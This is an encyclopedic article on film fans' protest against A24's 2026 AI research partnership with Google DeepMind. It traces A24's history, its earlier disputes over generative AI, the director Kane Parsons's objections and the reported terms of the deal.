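# The film-fan protest against A24's AI deal with Google

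## A24 and its audience before the dispute

On 22 June 2026, Google and A24, a New York film and television company, announced a research partnership on artificial intelligence (AI). Google agreed to invest about $75 million in A24, and the two companies said they would develop new tools for making and distributing films. *Google Invests $75 Million in A24 for New AI Partnership* (Knapp, 2026) described this as Google's first stake in a film studio. A24's research partner is Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that makes the Gemini and Veo models. Veo is generative AI, which is software that learns from existing text, pictures, sound or video and produces new material of the same kinds. Kotaku reported that within a day, members of A24's paid fan club were posting on X and Reddit that they had cancelled their memberships or were about to. Critics and some filmmakers also objected.

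### Making films and releasing them

A24 produces some films and distributes others, and many of its followers probably could not say which are which. A producer develops a script, finds the money, hires the director, cast and crew, and pays for the shoot and the editing. A distributor buys the right to release a film, often after seeing the finished version at a festival. It then books cinemas, cuts trailers, pays for advertising and later licenses the film to television and streaming services. A company that buys a finished film had no say in how it was made, so a new tool for planning or shooting affects only the films A24 produces itself. A24 has done little to distinguish the two groups. When it had produced 23 films in-house, ArtReview complained that the company's website listed them together with films it had only acquired.

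Scott Belsky, the A24 partner in charge of technology, named storyboarding as the main use A24 had in mind for DeepMind's help, according to Kotaku. A storyboard is a sequence of sketches, laid out like a comic strip, that shows what the camera will see from shot to shot, including how close it is, where the actors stand and which way everything moves. The audience never sees it, but the director uses it to work out a scene before the expensive days on set begin. The cinematographer, the designers and the stunt and effects crews use it to find out what they have to light, build and rehearse. A storyboard artist usually draws it from the script and talks with the director, though some directors, such as Ridley Scott and Bong Joon Ho, draw their own.

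### From distributor to studio

Daniel Katz, David Fenkel and John Hodges founded A24 in August 2012. Katz had worked in film finance at the investment firm Guggenheim Partners, Fenkel had run the small distributor Oscilloscope Laboratories, and Hodges came from Big Beach, the production company behind *Little Miss Sunshine*. They named it after the Autostrada A24, the Italian motorway Katz was driving on when he had the idea for the company.

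A24 began modestly, as a distributor. Shepherd's *The Billion-Dollar Underdog*, a 2025 feature on the company, recounts that the first film it bought, Roman Coppola's *A Glimpse Inside the Mind of Charles Swan III*, has a 16 per cent critics' score on Rotten Tomatoes. The sellers of *Frances Ha* did not answer A24's approaches. To win over the producers of Harmony Korine's *Spring Breakers*, A24 had interns track down gun-shaped bongs made of hand-blown glass. People walked out of the film's test screening in Manhattan, but it became the company's first hit in the spring of 2013. Over the next few years A24 picked up *Under the Skin*, *Ex Machina*, *Room* and *The Witch*, a horror film in seventeenth-century English by a first-time director, Robert Eggers.

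A24 began producing in 2015, according to Junkee. Its first original film, Barry Jenkins's *Moonlight*, came out in 2016 and won the Academy Award for Best Picture. *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, directed by Daniel Kwan and Daniel Scheinert, known as "the Daniels", followed in 2022. It cost $14 million, by Shepherd's figures, took more than $140 million worldwide and won seven Academy Awards. With that film and *The Whale*, A24 became the first studio to win Best Picture, Best Director and all four acting prizes in one night.

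A24 continued to buy other people's films. The film historian Kristin Thompson writes in *A24: A company of interest* (2024) that around that year's Venice festival the company acquired Luca Guadagnino's *Queer* and won a bidding contest for Brady Corbet's *The Brutalist*. A24 also makes television series, including *Euphoria* and *Beef*. By mid-2024 its library held more than 150 films and 50 series, according to TheWrap's *A24 Raises New Funding Led by Josh Kushner's Thrive Capital*.

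Most of A24's well-known films have a director with a strong personal style. Critics call such a director an *auteur*, French for "author", meaning someone viewers regard as the main author of a film and whose style they can recognise from one film to the next. Gillette (2023), in *Studio known for acclaimed movies like 'Uncut Gems' and 'Lady Bird'*, attributed A24's loyal following to films of this kind, citing Greta Gerwig's *Lady Bird* and Ari Aster's *Hereditary*.

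The company's dealings with directors seem to have borne this out, at least by the accounts of people who worked with it. Shepherd writes that A24 often let filmmakers keep final cut, the right to decide the finished version, which other studios tend to reserve for directors like Christopher Nolan. Michelle Yeoh, the star of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, recalled that nobody at A24 sent the Daniels notes questioning the scenes in which people have hot dogs for fingers. Brendan Fraser, who won an Oscar for *The Whale*, praised the company for staying out of the director's way. Both actors had reason to be grateful to A24, and several directors left once they could command larger budgets. Gerwig made *Barbie* for Warner Bros., and Eggers made *Nosferatu* for Focus Features. Still, the reputation was strong enough that Thompson titled an earlier essay, from 2022, *A24: the studio as auteur*,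 applying to the company a word normally used for directors.

### A following for the company itself

A24's founders wanted filmgoers to know the company by name, although most would struggle to name the distributor of the last film they saw. In 2012 they hired a New York design agency, GrandArmy, to draw a logo that looked modern but recalled the golden age of Hollywood. They had little money for television spots or billboards, so they advertised mostly online. Zoe Beyer, who joined as an intern in 2012 and later became creative director, led this work. Her team gave Ava, the android in *Ex Machina*, a profile on the dating app Tinder, where users took her for a real woman. It also wrote tweets in the voice of the goat from *The Witch*, and in 2018 it mailed out sinister dolls supposedly made by the child in *Hereditary*.

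A24 has also sold merchandise through its own shop, including a $65 *Hereditary* gingerbread-house kit, *Lighthouse*-themed beard oil, crossword books, rubbery hot-dog fingers and candles scented to suggest film genres, which Surface listed at $48. Thompson noted that A24 released some of its films on Blu-ray only through this shop, so American collectors who looked on Amazon found imports from Australia or France. Rivals mocked the merchandise for a while. Tom Quinn, the founder of the distributor Neon, promised in 2017 that his company would never sell $50 candles, though it has since sold $125 monkey figurines.

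By 2025 A24 had about three million followers on Instagram, more than twenty times as many as Magnolia Pictures, another American independent distributor. A Facebook group for its fans had 167,000 members, and new members had to answer a question quoted from *The Lighthouse*. Junkee found that much of Film Twitter, the loose community of critics, fans and film workers who talk about cinema on X, was devoted to A24's films, with fan accounts that only shared news about the company.

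Some A24 fans are cinephiles, people with a serious and informed interest in film, who would know directors like Korine or Claire Denis without A24's branding. Others discovered the company through *Euphoria* or its merchandise. Shepherd quotes the critic Sam Sanders, who found it hard to tell whether people who gushed over an "A24 film" were excited by the company or the film. Ana Andjelic, a brand analyst, told her that A24 had become "a shortcut to a subculture", because once you see one film and buy one item, other people know roughly who you are. No survey appears to have separated the cinephiles from the other fans, and the two groups overlap a good deal.

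### AAA24

In April 2022, A24 launched a paid membership scheme for fans called AAA24, short for "A24 All Access". It initially cost $5 a month. According to The Hustle's *Why did A24 launch a membership?*, members received the company's zines, small magazines that filmmakers such as Jonah Hill put together. They also joined the "Close Friends" list of A24's Instagram account, where the company posted giveaways and behind-the-scenes material, and got a birthday present, early access to new goods and 10 per cent off in the shop. Members who buy a Blu-ray there also receive a digital copy, according to A24's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The fee has never covered streaming of the films.

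A24 later added cinema tickets to its membership, which cost $5 a month or $55 a year in the summer of 2024. That summer, American members could claim one free ticket for the opening weekend of Ti West's *MaXXXine* at four cinema chains, according to What to Watch's *How to get free tickets to MaXXXine (or at most $5)*. A24 then made the offer permanent. Vendrell wrote in *A24 Makes Movie Tickets a Membership Perk* that, for an extra $5 a month, members would get a ticket to every new A24 film on its opening weekend, at almost any cinema showing it. Sundberg (2025) reported in *A24's members' club grows up* that the fee was $10 a month by February 2025, when A24 was advertising for a director of membership.

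A24 releases about 20 films a year, so a member who saw them all would pay around $6 a film, far below the usual American ticket price. Vendrell reported that A24 did not expect the free seats to add much to opening-weekend takings and was more likely to gain from sales of merchandise and other media. When a member cancels, they lose a cheap way to see films, and A24 loses $120 a year plus whatever they would have spent in its shop.

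A24 does not seem to have ever published how many members AAA24 has. The Instagram and Facebook follower counts are no substitute, because following an account is free. Without a membership total, nobody outside the company can say what share of members a given number of cancellations represents.

### Investors and bigger budgets

According to Shepherd, only 3.4 per cent of American independent films of the past two decades made a profit. A24's candles and television series therefore look like a way of paying for its films. They were not enough on their own, and A24 had taken money from financial investors well before its deal with Google.

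The usual account is that Guggenheim Partners, Katz's old employer, supplied A24's earliest money, but Hypebeast's *A24 Valued at $2.5 Billion USD Following $225 Million USD Equity Investment* credits a company called Eldridge. In 2016 A24 raised its line of credit with a group of banks from $50 million to $125 million. In March 2022 a group led by the investment firm Stripes bought shares for $225 million, which works out at 9 per cent of the company at its $2.5 billion valuation. Ken Fox, the founder of Stripes, joined the board.

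In June 2024 Thrive Capital, a New York firm best known for backing technology companies, led another funding round. The round valued A24 at $3.5 billion, 40 per cent more than two years before, at a time when many of the major studios were cutting spending on new work (Axios, 2024). Thrive's founder, Josh Kushner, joined the board. The companies did not disclose the amount raised, but Celluloid Junkie's *Latest A24 Investment Round Values the Indie Darling at $3.5 Billion* (2024) repeated a rumour of about $250 million in all, with roughly $75 million from Thrive. If that is right, Thrive paid about as much as Google would two years later, and its payment bought about 2 per cent of the company. Thrive was also an investor in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, so A24 had a backer with money in generative AI two years before the Google deal.

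A valuation of $3.5 billion is hard to justify with $14 million films, even successful ones. In the autumn of 2023, TheWrap reported that A24 planned to add more commercial projects to its art-house films, including action pictures and projects based on well-known titles. An A24 production executive told the outlet that auteur-led films were high-risk and put off potential buyers. Aster's *Beau Is Afraid* had provided some evidence for this view that year, earning back only about a third of its $35 million cost.

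The budgets then rose quickly. Alex Garland's *Civil War* (2024) cost $50 million, the most A24 had yet spent on a production, and took $127 million. *Marty Supreme*, Josh Safdie's film about a table-tennis player, cost $70 million a year later and took $192 million, a record for the company at the time. A source close to A24 answered "None" when Shepherd asked which lines the company would refuse to cross as it grew.

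A24 kept its directors and gave them larger projects based on more familiar material. In April 2026, two months before the Google deal, it announced a film of the video game *Elden Ring*, written and directed by Garland, and a new version of *The Texas Chainsaw Massacre* from Curry Barker, a young horror director.

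## 2024 and 2025: earlier disputes over AI at A24

Fans had complained about A24 and generative AI at least three times before the Google deal. In April 2024 they objected to the company's own advertising, in January 2025 to the sound editing of a film that A24 had bought after it was finished, and in August 2025 to a plan to build AI tools for A24's directors. Between these disputes, A24 released a horror film whose makers stated in the closing credits that they had not used generative AI, and a festival audience applauded the line.

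### The *Civil War* posters

*Civil War* opened on 12 April 2024. Within a week, A24 had posted pictures on Instagram of American landmarks after the film's fictional war. Soldiers patrolled the lake outside San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts, the Las Vegas Sphere was blackened with holes where panels had been, and tour boats carried refugees along the Chicago River. PetaPixel's *A24 Criticized For Using AI-Generated Movie Posters for 'Civil War'* (2024) reported five pictures, and ComingSoon's *Civil War's New 'AI' Movie Posters Spark Controversy* reported six. A24 also hung some of the pictures as posters in a couple of places.

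By 17 April people on X were looking for mistakes in the pictures. The Chicago poster showed the two Marina Towers on opposite banks of the river, though they stand on the same side. A wrecked car in the Miami picture had three doors. A giant swan sat on one of the lakes, and some users guessed that it was meant to be a swan-shaped pedal boat. Image generators often make errors like these because they build a picture from patterns in other pictures, with no map to check it against.

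Some complaints were about the posters' errors and content rather than the use of software itself. One user, Sam's Myth, admitted to using automatic fill tools but objected that A24 "could've paid a human" to tie the images together and correct the obvious errors. Others objected that none of the scenes shown is in the film. 80 Level's *A24 Is Under Fire Because of AI-Generated Posters for Civil War* quoted a viewer who loved A24 "with all my heart" and could not understand why it was selling "a movie that doesn't exist".

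A24 did not reply to the criticism, according to PetaPixel, but an unnamed source close to the film confirmed to The Hollywood Reporter that these were "AI images inspired by the movie". The source said the whole film was a big "what if" and the campaign was meant to extend that idea to social media.

AI images were already controversial in spring 2024. In March, viewers had attacked the horror film *Late Night with the Devil* for using them, and they had also accused Netflix of putting manipulated images in a true-crime documentary. But the *Civil War* posters were advertising, which is a distributor's own work, so nobody could attribute them to the director's taste. A24's online marketing had also been part of its appeal.

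### The credit in *Heretic*

A24 released the horror film *Heretic* on 8 November 2024. The directors, Scott Beck and Bryan Woods, ended it with the notice "No generative AI was used in the making of this film." The critic Reyna Cervantes reported "massive applause" for the notice at a festival, according to PetaPixel's *Horror Film 'Heretic' Praised for 'No Generative AI' Message on Closing Credits* (2024), and other critics asked more directors to copy it.

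Woods did not expect anyone to suspect *Heretic* of using generative AI, since it has few visual effects, but the directors wanted people to start talking about the subject. In The A.V. Club's *Heretic directors say A24 supported their anti-generative AI position*, Woods objected that an algorithm can take all of human art off the internet and repackage it for somebody else's profit. "I don't know why that's legal," he said. He called the technology amazing but proposed burying it with nuclear warheads. He expected AI to replace jobs very quickly and thought the arts were especially exposed because the film business is so greedy.

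It is unclear how much of this A24 shared. Dark Horizons' *"Heretic" Credits Include 'No A.I.' Statement* quotes Beck as saying that "as far as we're aware, they're absolutely fine with it", which sounds more like nobody had objected than like a company policy. Beck also praised A24 as a home where filmmakers work with human beings, not algorithms. The A.V. Club recalled the *Civil War* posters and remarked that the notice suited the studio anyway. A24 got the goodwill without promising anything about its other films, although some fans later held it to the directors' words.

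### Hungarian vowels in *The Brutalist*

In Brady Corbet's *The Brutalist*, Adrien Brody plays László Tóth, a Hungarian-Jewish architect who survives the Holocaust and emigrates to the United States. A24 only distributed the film in the United States and did not make the decisions about its sound. Those decisions became public in January 2025, when the film's editor, Dávid Jancsó, gave an interview to the trade site RedShark News.

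Brody and his co-star Felicity Jones had worked with a dialect coach on their Hungarian. Jancsó, a native speaker, wanted it good enough that Hungarians would notice nothing wrong. The production first tried having other actors re-record some of the sounds, according to Michigan Public's *Why an acting voice coach isn't angry about Adrien Brody's AI-assisted Oscar* (2025). When that failed, it turned to Respeecher, a Ukrainian program that converts one person's recorded speech into another person's voice. Jancsó recorded his own voice for the program, and the team used the results to correct particular sounds in the actors' lines.

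A sound editor could have done the same by hand in the audio software Pro Tools, but Jancsó said there was so much Hungarian dialogue that the team would still have been in post-production. No Film School's *How Did 'The Brutalist' Utilize AI in Post Production?* noted in the film's defence that it cost less than $10 million. It is less clear how much of the dialogue the team altered. PetaPixel's *The Use of AI in 'The Brutalist' Has Moved Fans to Brand* (2025) mentions a two-minute passage in which Brody reads a letter, which does not sound like enough to hold up a film for months.

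Some viewers felt cheated. HuffPost UK's *Brutalist Director Brady Corbet Responds To Intense Backlash Over The Film's Use* quoted one who compared Brody to a favourite baseball player caught taking steroids and added, "I feel lied to." Another pointed to actors who learn a language for one role. The A.V. Club's *Machines triumph over art once again* found it ironic that a film about an artist's integrity had used AI as a shortcut.

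On 20 January, Corbet said that both actors' performances were "completely their own" and that the sound team had used Respeecher only on Hungarian dialogue, to refine "certain vowels and letters". He called the work a manual process and said that no English had been changed. Good Morning America's *'The Brutalist' director responds to film's controversy over using AI* prints the fullest version of his statement.

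Corbet's denial about the buildings in *The Brutalist* is harder to accept. RedShark News had first reported that generative AI produced architectural drawings and finished buildings for the closing sequence. Corbet replied that nobody working under Judy Becker, the production designer, had used AI "to create or render any of the buildings" and that artists had drawn every image by hand. Yet Becker had told Filmmaker Magazine in December 2022 that an architecture consultant, Griffin Frazen, used the image generator Midjourney to produce three Brutalist buildings quickly. An illustrator was then to redraw them, according to PC Gamer's *Film director clarifies that historical epic The Brutalist did use AI*. RedShark News' *The Brutalist and the ongoing debate about the role of AI* called the lines "a bit more blurred" than Corbet's statement allowed. Probably the software supplied starting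 ideas and a person drew what appears on screen. Whether that counts as creating a building with AI depends on how much of the design came from the software.

Despite the dispute, *The Brutalist* won three Oscars from ten nominations, including Best Actor for Brody, according to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy. The school suggested that award bodies adopt a rating system for AI use. Brody's win in March revived the argument, though Michigan Public spoke to a voice coach who was not angry about it. Jancsó had said in the original interview that talking about AI was controversial in the industry and "shouldn't be".

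### Scott Belsky and A24 Labs

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after Corbet's statement, The Verge reported that A24 had hired Scott Belsky as a partner. Belsky had founded Behance, a site where designers and artists show their work, and was chief strategy officer at Adobe, which makes Photoshop and the image generator Firefly. According to News Minimalist's *Adobe executive Scott Belsky joins A24 as partner to support filmmakers* (2025), his job at A24 was to create tools for filmmakers. The newsletter FutureParty described him as filling a new role, head of technology and innovation, and guessed that A24 wanted someone who could bring in new technology while protecting creativity and copyright.

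That guess had some basis. Adobe's page of Scott Belsky's posts lists one from December 2024, "An artist's style is precious", which supports a legal right for creators against people who use AI to imitate their style for commercial gain. So A24 had hired someone who took artists' complaints seriously and believed a company could answer them while continuing to build AI software.

A24 named Belsky's team A24 Labs. Fans mostly heard of it from The New Yorker, which published a long report on the company in the last week of August 2025. That date is inferred from RP Weekly's newsletter *Hella Hello*, which covered the article as that week's news alongside Manchester United's defeat by Grimsby Town on 27 August. Several outlets then wrote that A24 was launching an AI division, but in June a Luma event page had already introduced Belsky as the founder of A24 Labs.

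Belsky told The New Yorker that he was assembling engineers and designers who regarded storytelling as "the ultimate delivery mechanism for inspiration and hard truths". The Daily Dot's *A24 needs to check themselves before they wreck themselves* lists their planned work, which included predictive marketing and audience discovery. Predictive marketing uses records of past behaviour, such as ticket sales or clicks on a trailer, to estimate who will respond to an advertisement before the company pays for it. Audience discovery looks for people who would probably enjoy a film but whom the usual campaign would miss. Nandan, another executive quoted in the article, hoped AI could help studios reach "microcommunities" in this way.

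The other uses involved the filmmakers. A director could debate a character's psychology with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A writer might ask it, for example, whether a character would forgive her brother. Directors could also use AI for "pre-visualizing characters, costumes, and particular scenes" before a shoot, the use closest to the storyboard project A24 would announce in 2026. Film crews have long done this with sketches, costume drawings and rough computer animation. An image generator does it in seconds from a written description, so a director can consider many costume designs before any are sewn.

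Belsky argued that "the world's greatest creators should be able to take more creative risk". His reasoning seems to be that directors will try more strange ideas if it costs little to see how they look. Nandan presented the tools as a safe way for filmmakers to try AI.

The New Yorker posted the article on X, where fans and industry workers attacked it. One wrote that it was "time to start burning all of that goodwill built up over the past decade". Another called an AI division at the best-known name in independent cinema terrible for the whole industry, whatever one felt about A24. A third preferred the view of AI in *Heretic* to the company's. Someone else predicted that A24 would drive away its best talent.

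Other reactions were milder. *A24 Labs and the Future of Creativity* (Malachi B., 2025), published on the fan site RGN 99, described a mixed reception, with many people unsurprised because they accepted AI as the future of the business. RP Weekly did not think A24 was selling out. It compared the creative process to a river running from ideas to logistics, and argued that AI does more harm the further upstream a filmmaker uses it. It considered A24's plans mostly downstream and so fairly harmless. That is plausible for the marketing tools but less convincing for a program that discusses why a character behaves as she does, because questions of character are among the most upstream parts of filmmaking.

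### What Daniel Kwan had said

One of the angriest posts concerned Daniel Kwan, who directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once* with Daniel Scheinert. The fan wrote that Kwan had given a speech the month before "urging the industry to quit this AI bullshit", and that the studio to which he had brought seven Oscars was now opening an AI division.

Kwan did speak in West Hollywood in July 2025. Clownfish TV's *Daniel Kwan Sounds the Alarm on AI*, which summarises The Hollywood Reporter's coverage, says he warned of an existential threat to filmmaking and wanted studios, unions and technology companies to agree on firm rules before AI became entrenched. The reports do not quite describe a call to quit. The Clownfish TV piece also describes Scheinert as cautiously optimistic about AI as a tool, if people use it responsibly.

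Kwan explained his position at length in January 2026 in HitRecord's *The AI debate is fracturing the creator community*, a recorded conversation with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. He said AI was "fundamentally incompatible with our current systems and institutions", meaning the laws and business rules under which people make films. RP Weekly had shortened his view in August to AI being incompatible with the industry, which sounds much more final. Kwan wanted to rebuild those systems so that filmmakers could use AI responsibly. He said that a complete stop "isn't viable" and could do harm, that AI had benefits worth discussing, and that films had used versions of it for crowd scenes since *The Lord of the Rings*.

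He worried about who would set the terms. His example was Uber, which began as cheap and convenient, captured the market, and then charged passengers more while paying drivers badly. He feared that technology companies would do the same to film unless everyone who works in it negotiated together. He also complained that too many of Hollywood's conversations about AI happened "in secret and behind closed doors". He did not blame people whose first reaction to the benefits was "hell no", because nobody had yet established basic rules of consent.

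By then Kwan and his producing partner, Jonathan Wang, had started the Creators Coalition on AI to organise that negotiation. They announced it in December 2025, earlier than planned, after a deal between Disney and OpenAI that Kwan said had "completely blindsided" Hollywood. FutureParty reported that the founders insisted the group was not against AI.

The fan's paraphrase was therefore unfair to Kwan, but the contrast with A24 had some basis. A studio team that makes tools with its own directors might well fit his idea of filmmakers building AI on their own terms. But a studio that develops them privately, before any agreement with the people who will have to use them, is closer to what he was warning about. The New Yorker's report did not make clear which approach A24 Labs would take.

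### What A24 could have learned

In June 2026, Kotaku called the *Civil War* posters the "first warning" and supposed that A24's executives must live in a "fully insulated bubble" to have missed it. The warning was probably easier to see afterwards. *Civil War* was a hit despite its posters, and Brody won an Oscar for the performance that viewers had compared to doping. An executive could reasonably have concluded from those results that the complaints came from a small number of people who would see the films anyway. The angry posts that journalists quoted could not disprove this, because they did not show how many fans agreed.

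The earlier disputes gave A24 evidence that many people were angry at having to find out about the use of AI for themselves. Fans spotted the errors in the posters, an editor mentioned Respeecher in a trade interview, and most fans learned of A24 Labs from a magazine article. The credit in *Heretic* was the only time an A24 release told its audience plainly about AI. People applauded, though for a refusal to use AI. A24 could at least have explained what its tools would do, whose work they had been trained on and whether directors could turn them down. In October 2025, two months after The New Yorker's report, Malachi B. wrote that A24 had said little about how it would use AI.

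## June 2026: Backrooms, its director's objection and the Google deal

When A24 announced the Google deal on 22 June 2026, it was enjoying its biggest success ever, the horror film *Backrooms*. The film's director, Kane Parsons, had said in an interview at the start of the month that he would probably get rid of generative AI if he could. He was not talking about Google, since the deal was not yet public, but his view was awkward for a studio celebrating his success.

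### From a YouTube test to A24's biggest film

The idea grew out of a photograph of an empty room with yellow walls, which circulated on the message board 4chan in 2019. People online imagined the room as part of an endless maze that a person could fall into by accident. In January 2022 Parsons, who was 16, posted a nine-minute film on YouTube that looked like a recording made by someone lost in the maze. According to The Blurb, he meant it as a test of visual effects, and it drew 20 million views in two weeks. He followed it with more than 20 episodes, and the series has passed 200 million views.

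Parsons made the videos with Blender, a free 3D graphics program, according to Bloody Disgusting's *‘Backrooms’ Director Kane Parsons Is No Fan of Generative AI*. An artist working in Blender builds a room out of points and flat surfaces, covers the surfaces with wallpaper or carpet, places the lamps and moves a virtual camera through it. The program then calculates the lighting in each frame. The work is slow, and the artist makes or chooses nearly everything in the picture. A person using an image generator can type "an empty yellow office", and the software fills in whatever the words leave open, including the pattern on the walls.

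The film had a $10 million budget, according to Interview Magazine's *Kane Parsons Can’t Escape the Backrooms*, and Parsons worked from a script by Will Soodik. Renate Reinsve and Chiwetel Ejiofor played the leads. A24 was one of several companies that produced the film, so it had backed Parsons since before the shoot, whereas it bought *The Brutalist* already finished.

*Backrooms* opened in the United States on 29 May 2026 and took $81 million in its first weekend, A24's largest opening ever. On 22 June, a few hours before the Google announcement, Mallik (2026) reported in *Backrooms Worldwide Box Office* that the film had become A24's first to pass $300 million worldwide. The company's previous record was $192 million, set by *Marty Supreme*, which had cost seven times as much to make. mxdwn Movies' *A24’s Backrooms Surpasses $350 Million At The Global Box Office* (2026) put the total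 above $350 million on 9 July, and by early December it was about $400 million.

### Why viewers saw AI in it

The maze in the film builds itself from people's memories. The Muse's *Backrooms as a metaphor for artificial intelligence* describes how the maze repeats each memory and gets more details wrong each time, until paintings lose their shape and couches sink into the floor. The maze also makes imitations of people, called Still Lifes, with doubled features and far too many fingers. For years, extra fingers were the easiest way to spot an AI-generated image. *Do filmmakers have nightmares about generative AI?*, an essay on RogerEbert.com, highlights a line in which a character compares the place to describing a dog to someone who has never seen one and then asking them to draw it.

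Den of Geek's *Backrooms Is the First Horror Movie of the AI Era* compares the creatures to the increasingly grotesque pictures people get in a game where they ask ChatGPT to copy an image, then to copy the copy. Horror Homeroom (2026) had already written of "copies of copies" on 12 June. So at least some of the audience saw *Backrooms* as a film about AI before they knew that A24 was about to take money from Google.

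The film also makes sense without being read as a comment on AI. Cinematary notes that the story is set in 1990 and suggests that Parsons sees AI as only the latest form of something much older, which also produced identical shops and offices with meaningless paintings on the walls. Furniture stuck in the floor is a common fault in video games and 3D scenes, and anyone who learned to make films in Blender would have seen it without using AI. Parsons also posted the first video before most people had tried an image generator.

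Bloody Disgusting reports that actors in heavy make-up and prosthetics played the Still Lifes, with some computer graphics added, so the filmmakers didn't need an image generator for them either. Robert Bobroczkyi, who is 7 feet 7 inches tall, plays the main one.

Parsons has at least encouraged people to wonder about the fictional maze's sources, asking in Writing Studio's *Backrooms*, "What is it building itself out of?" Artists have been asking AI companies much the same question.

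### What Parsons objected to

Parsons told the newspaper The Australian that he was "in the same boat as most well-adjusted people" on generative AI and, given the power to "make generative AI disappear forever", would probably use it. Edwards (2026) reported his comments in *Director of one of 2026's biggest surprise horror hits slams GenAI* on 4 June, 18 days before the Google announcement.

One of his reasons was that he gets no enjoyment from the tools, and using them "defeats the purpose entirely for me". That objection would still apply if AI produced excellent pictures and AI companies paid every artist whose work they had used to train it. Beyond his own work, he complained of billboards and signs that are "obvious AI slop", meaning careless machine-made material, and described generative AI as "less like innovation than a symptom of a broader cultural and economic rot".

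Dunn reports in *‘Backrooms’ Director Kane Parsons Says Using AI ‘Defeats the Purpose’ of Filmmaking* that Parsons could imagine AI making some visual-effects tasks less laborious. He added that this was hard to discuss objectively while there were "so many genuinely harmful consequences already happening". Bloody Disgusting printed only the end of that thought, which makes him sound more absolute than he was. He also wanted to make AI a subject of his art, using its imagery and examining what it stands for, without letting it make the art.

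His answer on American television was stricter. mxdwn Movies' *Backrooms Director Kane Parsons Will "Absolutely Not" Be Embracing AI* (2026) quotes a CBS interview from the same week, when the film had just taken about $100 million in six days. Parsons said that art is a way of processing life and that he saw no value in "outsourcing any element of that". The two interviews are consistent if he regards some effects work as labour that a machine could do without affecting the art. Cutting an actor out of the background frame by frame might count as such labour, but storyboarding almost certainly would not, because it involves deciding what the camera sees in a scene.

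When the Google deal became public, journalists immediately connected it with Parsons. Bonk (2026), in *A24 Takes On Google Money Build AI Tools*, wrote beneath the headline that "one imagines Kane Parsons is less than pleased". This was a reasonable guess. The June interviews show what he thought of generative AI before the announcement, but not what he thought of the Google deal or whether A24 had told him about it.

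Parsons did not soften his position afterwards. In an interview on 10 November, he rejected the idea that new artists must take up AI or be left behind (Welch, 2026, *‘Backrooms’ Director Kane Parsons Says He’s ‘Anti-AI’*).

### The terms of the Google deal

The Wall Street Journal first reported the deal, and the companies confirmed it the same day. Google's blog post about it was short and general, so most of the specific terms come from the Journal and from unnamed people who spoke to other reporters.

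The post has one sentence about money, which states that Google "has made an investment in A24" but doesn't give the amount. The Journal reported that it was about $75 million, and Lee, in the Los Angeles Times report *Google invests $75 million in A24*, gave the same figure, citing a person familiar with the partnership. This is more than seven times the budget of *Backrooms*, but less than half the $175 million or so that Cabili (2026), in *Google is investing $75 million in A24*, gives as the cost of Alex Garland's *Elden Ring* film. The investment is tiny for Google. The Next Web's *Google invests $75 million in A24* compares it with the $175 billion to $185 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, which works out at more than $75 million every four hours.

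It is less clear exactly what Google bought. Cabili writes that it took a stake, and The Next Web calls this an equity stake, meaning shares in the company. Knapp also calls it a stake but reports that the money was tied to the AI deal and was "not a capital raise". These accounts can all be right. In a capital raise, a company sells shares to one or more investors at a price that values the whole company, usually to fund its general business. A24 did this with Thrive Capital in 2024. Google may have received shares as part of a research agreement, without a wider funding round. If it paid the 2024 price, it owns about 2 per cent of A24, or less if the price has risen. Google probably holds equity, but neither company's public statement confirms it. The blog post does not mention shares, a board seat or voting rights.

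Cabili describes the agreement as multiyear and nonexclusive. In its post, Google refers to "multiple projects over time" and gives no end date. The Next Web explains that, because the agreement is nonexclusive, A24 can keep using other companies' tools. Presumably, Google can sign similar agreements with other studios.

A24 and its filmmakers get access to DeepMind's research and infrastructure, according to No Film School's *What A24's New AI Partnership With Google Could Mean for Filmmakers*. Infrastructure most likely means the computers and software needed to run large AI models, which A24 Labs, a team of 20, could not build for itself. In return, DeepMind gets what Google's post calls "invaluable feedback and guidance from leading artists". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said the best way to make tools for artists was "to work directly with them". Eli Collins,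 a vice president of product at DeepMind, said breakthroughs come from getting technology to "the best minds in the field".

DeepMind also gains an association with A24. The Next Web wrote that the real value for Google lay in becoming the AI company that filmmakers choose rather than resist. In survey data A24 had shared with the press, more than half of moviegoers called themselves fans of the company. Neither A24 nor Google put a price on the association, but a little-known studio could have supplied feedback just as well.

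Fans probably cared most about the term that bars Google from using A24's films. Cabili reports that A24's film and television library, and the rest of its "content data", are off-limits to Google. Lee's source said the partnership was not a data training agreement, in which A24 would sell films for a model to learn from. The Next Web concluded that Google cannot train its models on the catalogue. These reports agree, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but Google's own post does not mention the promise, and nobody has published the clause.

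The promise is also narrower than it might seem. A director who tries a tool and corrects its mistakes produces new material, such as scripts, sketches and notes on what went wrong. DeepMind wants this kind of feedback from the partnership, and it may not count as library or content data. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers the trailers A24 has put on YouTube, which Google owns. The promise doesn't protect other artists whose work Google may have used to train its existing models.

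Google wrote that A24 and its filmmakers "can help shape" the technology, which sounds voluntary, and Belsky spoke of preserving creative control. The announcement does not require A24's directors to use the tools, but it does not guarantee them a right to refuse either. Such a right would also need protection in practice, because a producer can set a budget or schedule that leaves no room for a storyboard artist without ordering anyone to use a storyboard program.

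Cabili reports that DeepMind and A24 began talking before Belsky joined A24 from Adobe in January 2025. They had therefore been in contact for at least 16 months before A24's audience heard about the deal, including throughout the argument over A24 Labs in August 2025. Hassabis said DeepMind wanted to work with filmmakers "from the beginning".

### The storyboard application

A24 Labs named one project at the launch, an application that uses AI to generate storyboards. Cabili calls it an early project already under way, while ScreenHub's *A24 and Google have partnered to develop AI filmmaking tools* calls it one of the core applications. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and A24 team up on AI filmmaking research* says there are no concrete products yet. A24 Labs has probably started building the application but not finished it. It is unclear whether the application runs on DeepMind's models,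 although Kotaku reported that A24 wanted DeepMind's help with storyboarding.

The published descriptions cover only the middle of the process. The application produces storyboards, which the director and crew can check for practical problems before the shoot. A drawing might show that the camera needs to stand where the set has a wall, which costs less to discover on paper than with 60 people waiting. TechRepublic's *AI Goes Hollywood* mentions "logistical issues" of this kind. Its wording suggests that people, not the software, find the problems by looking at the storyboards.

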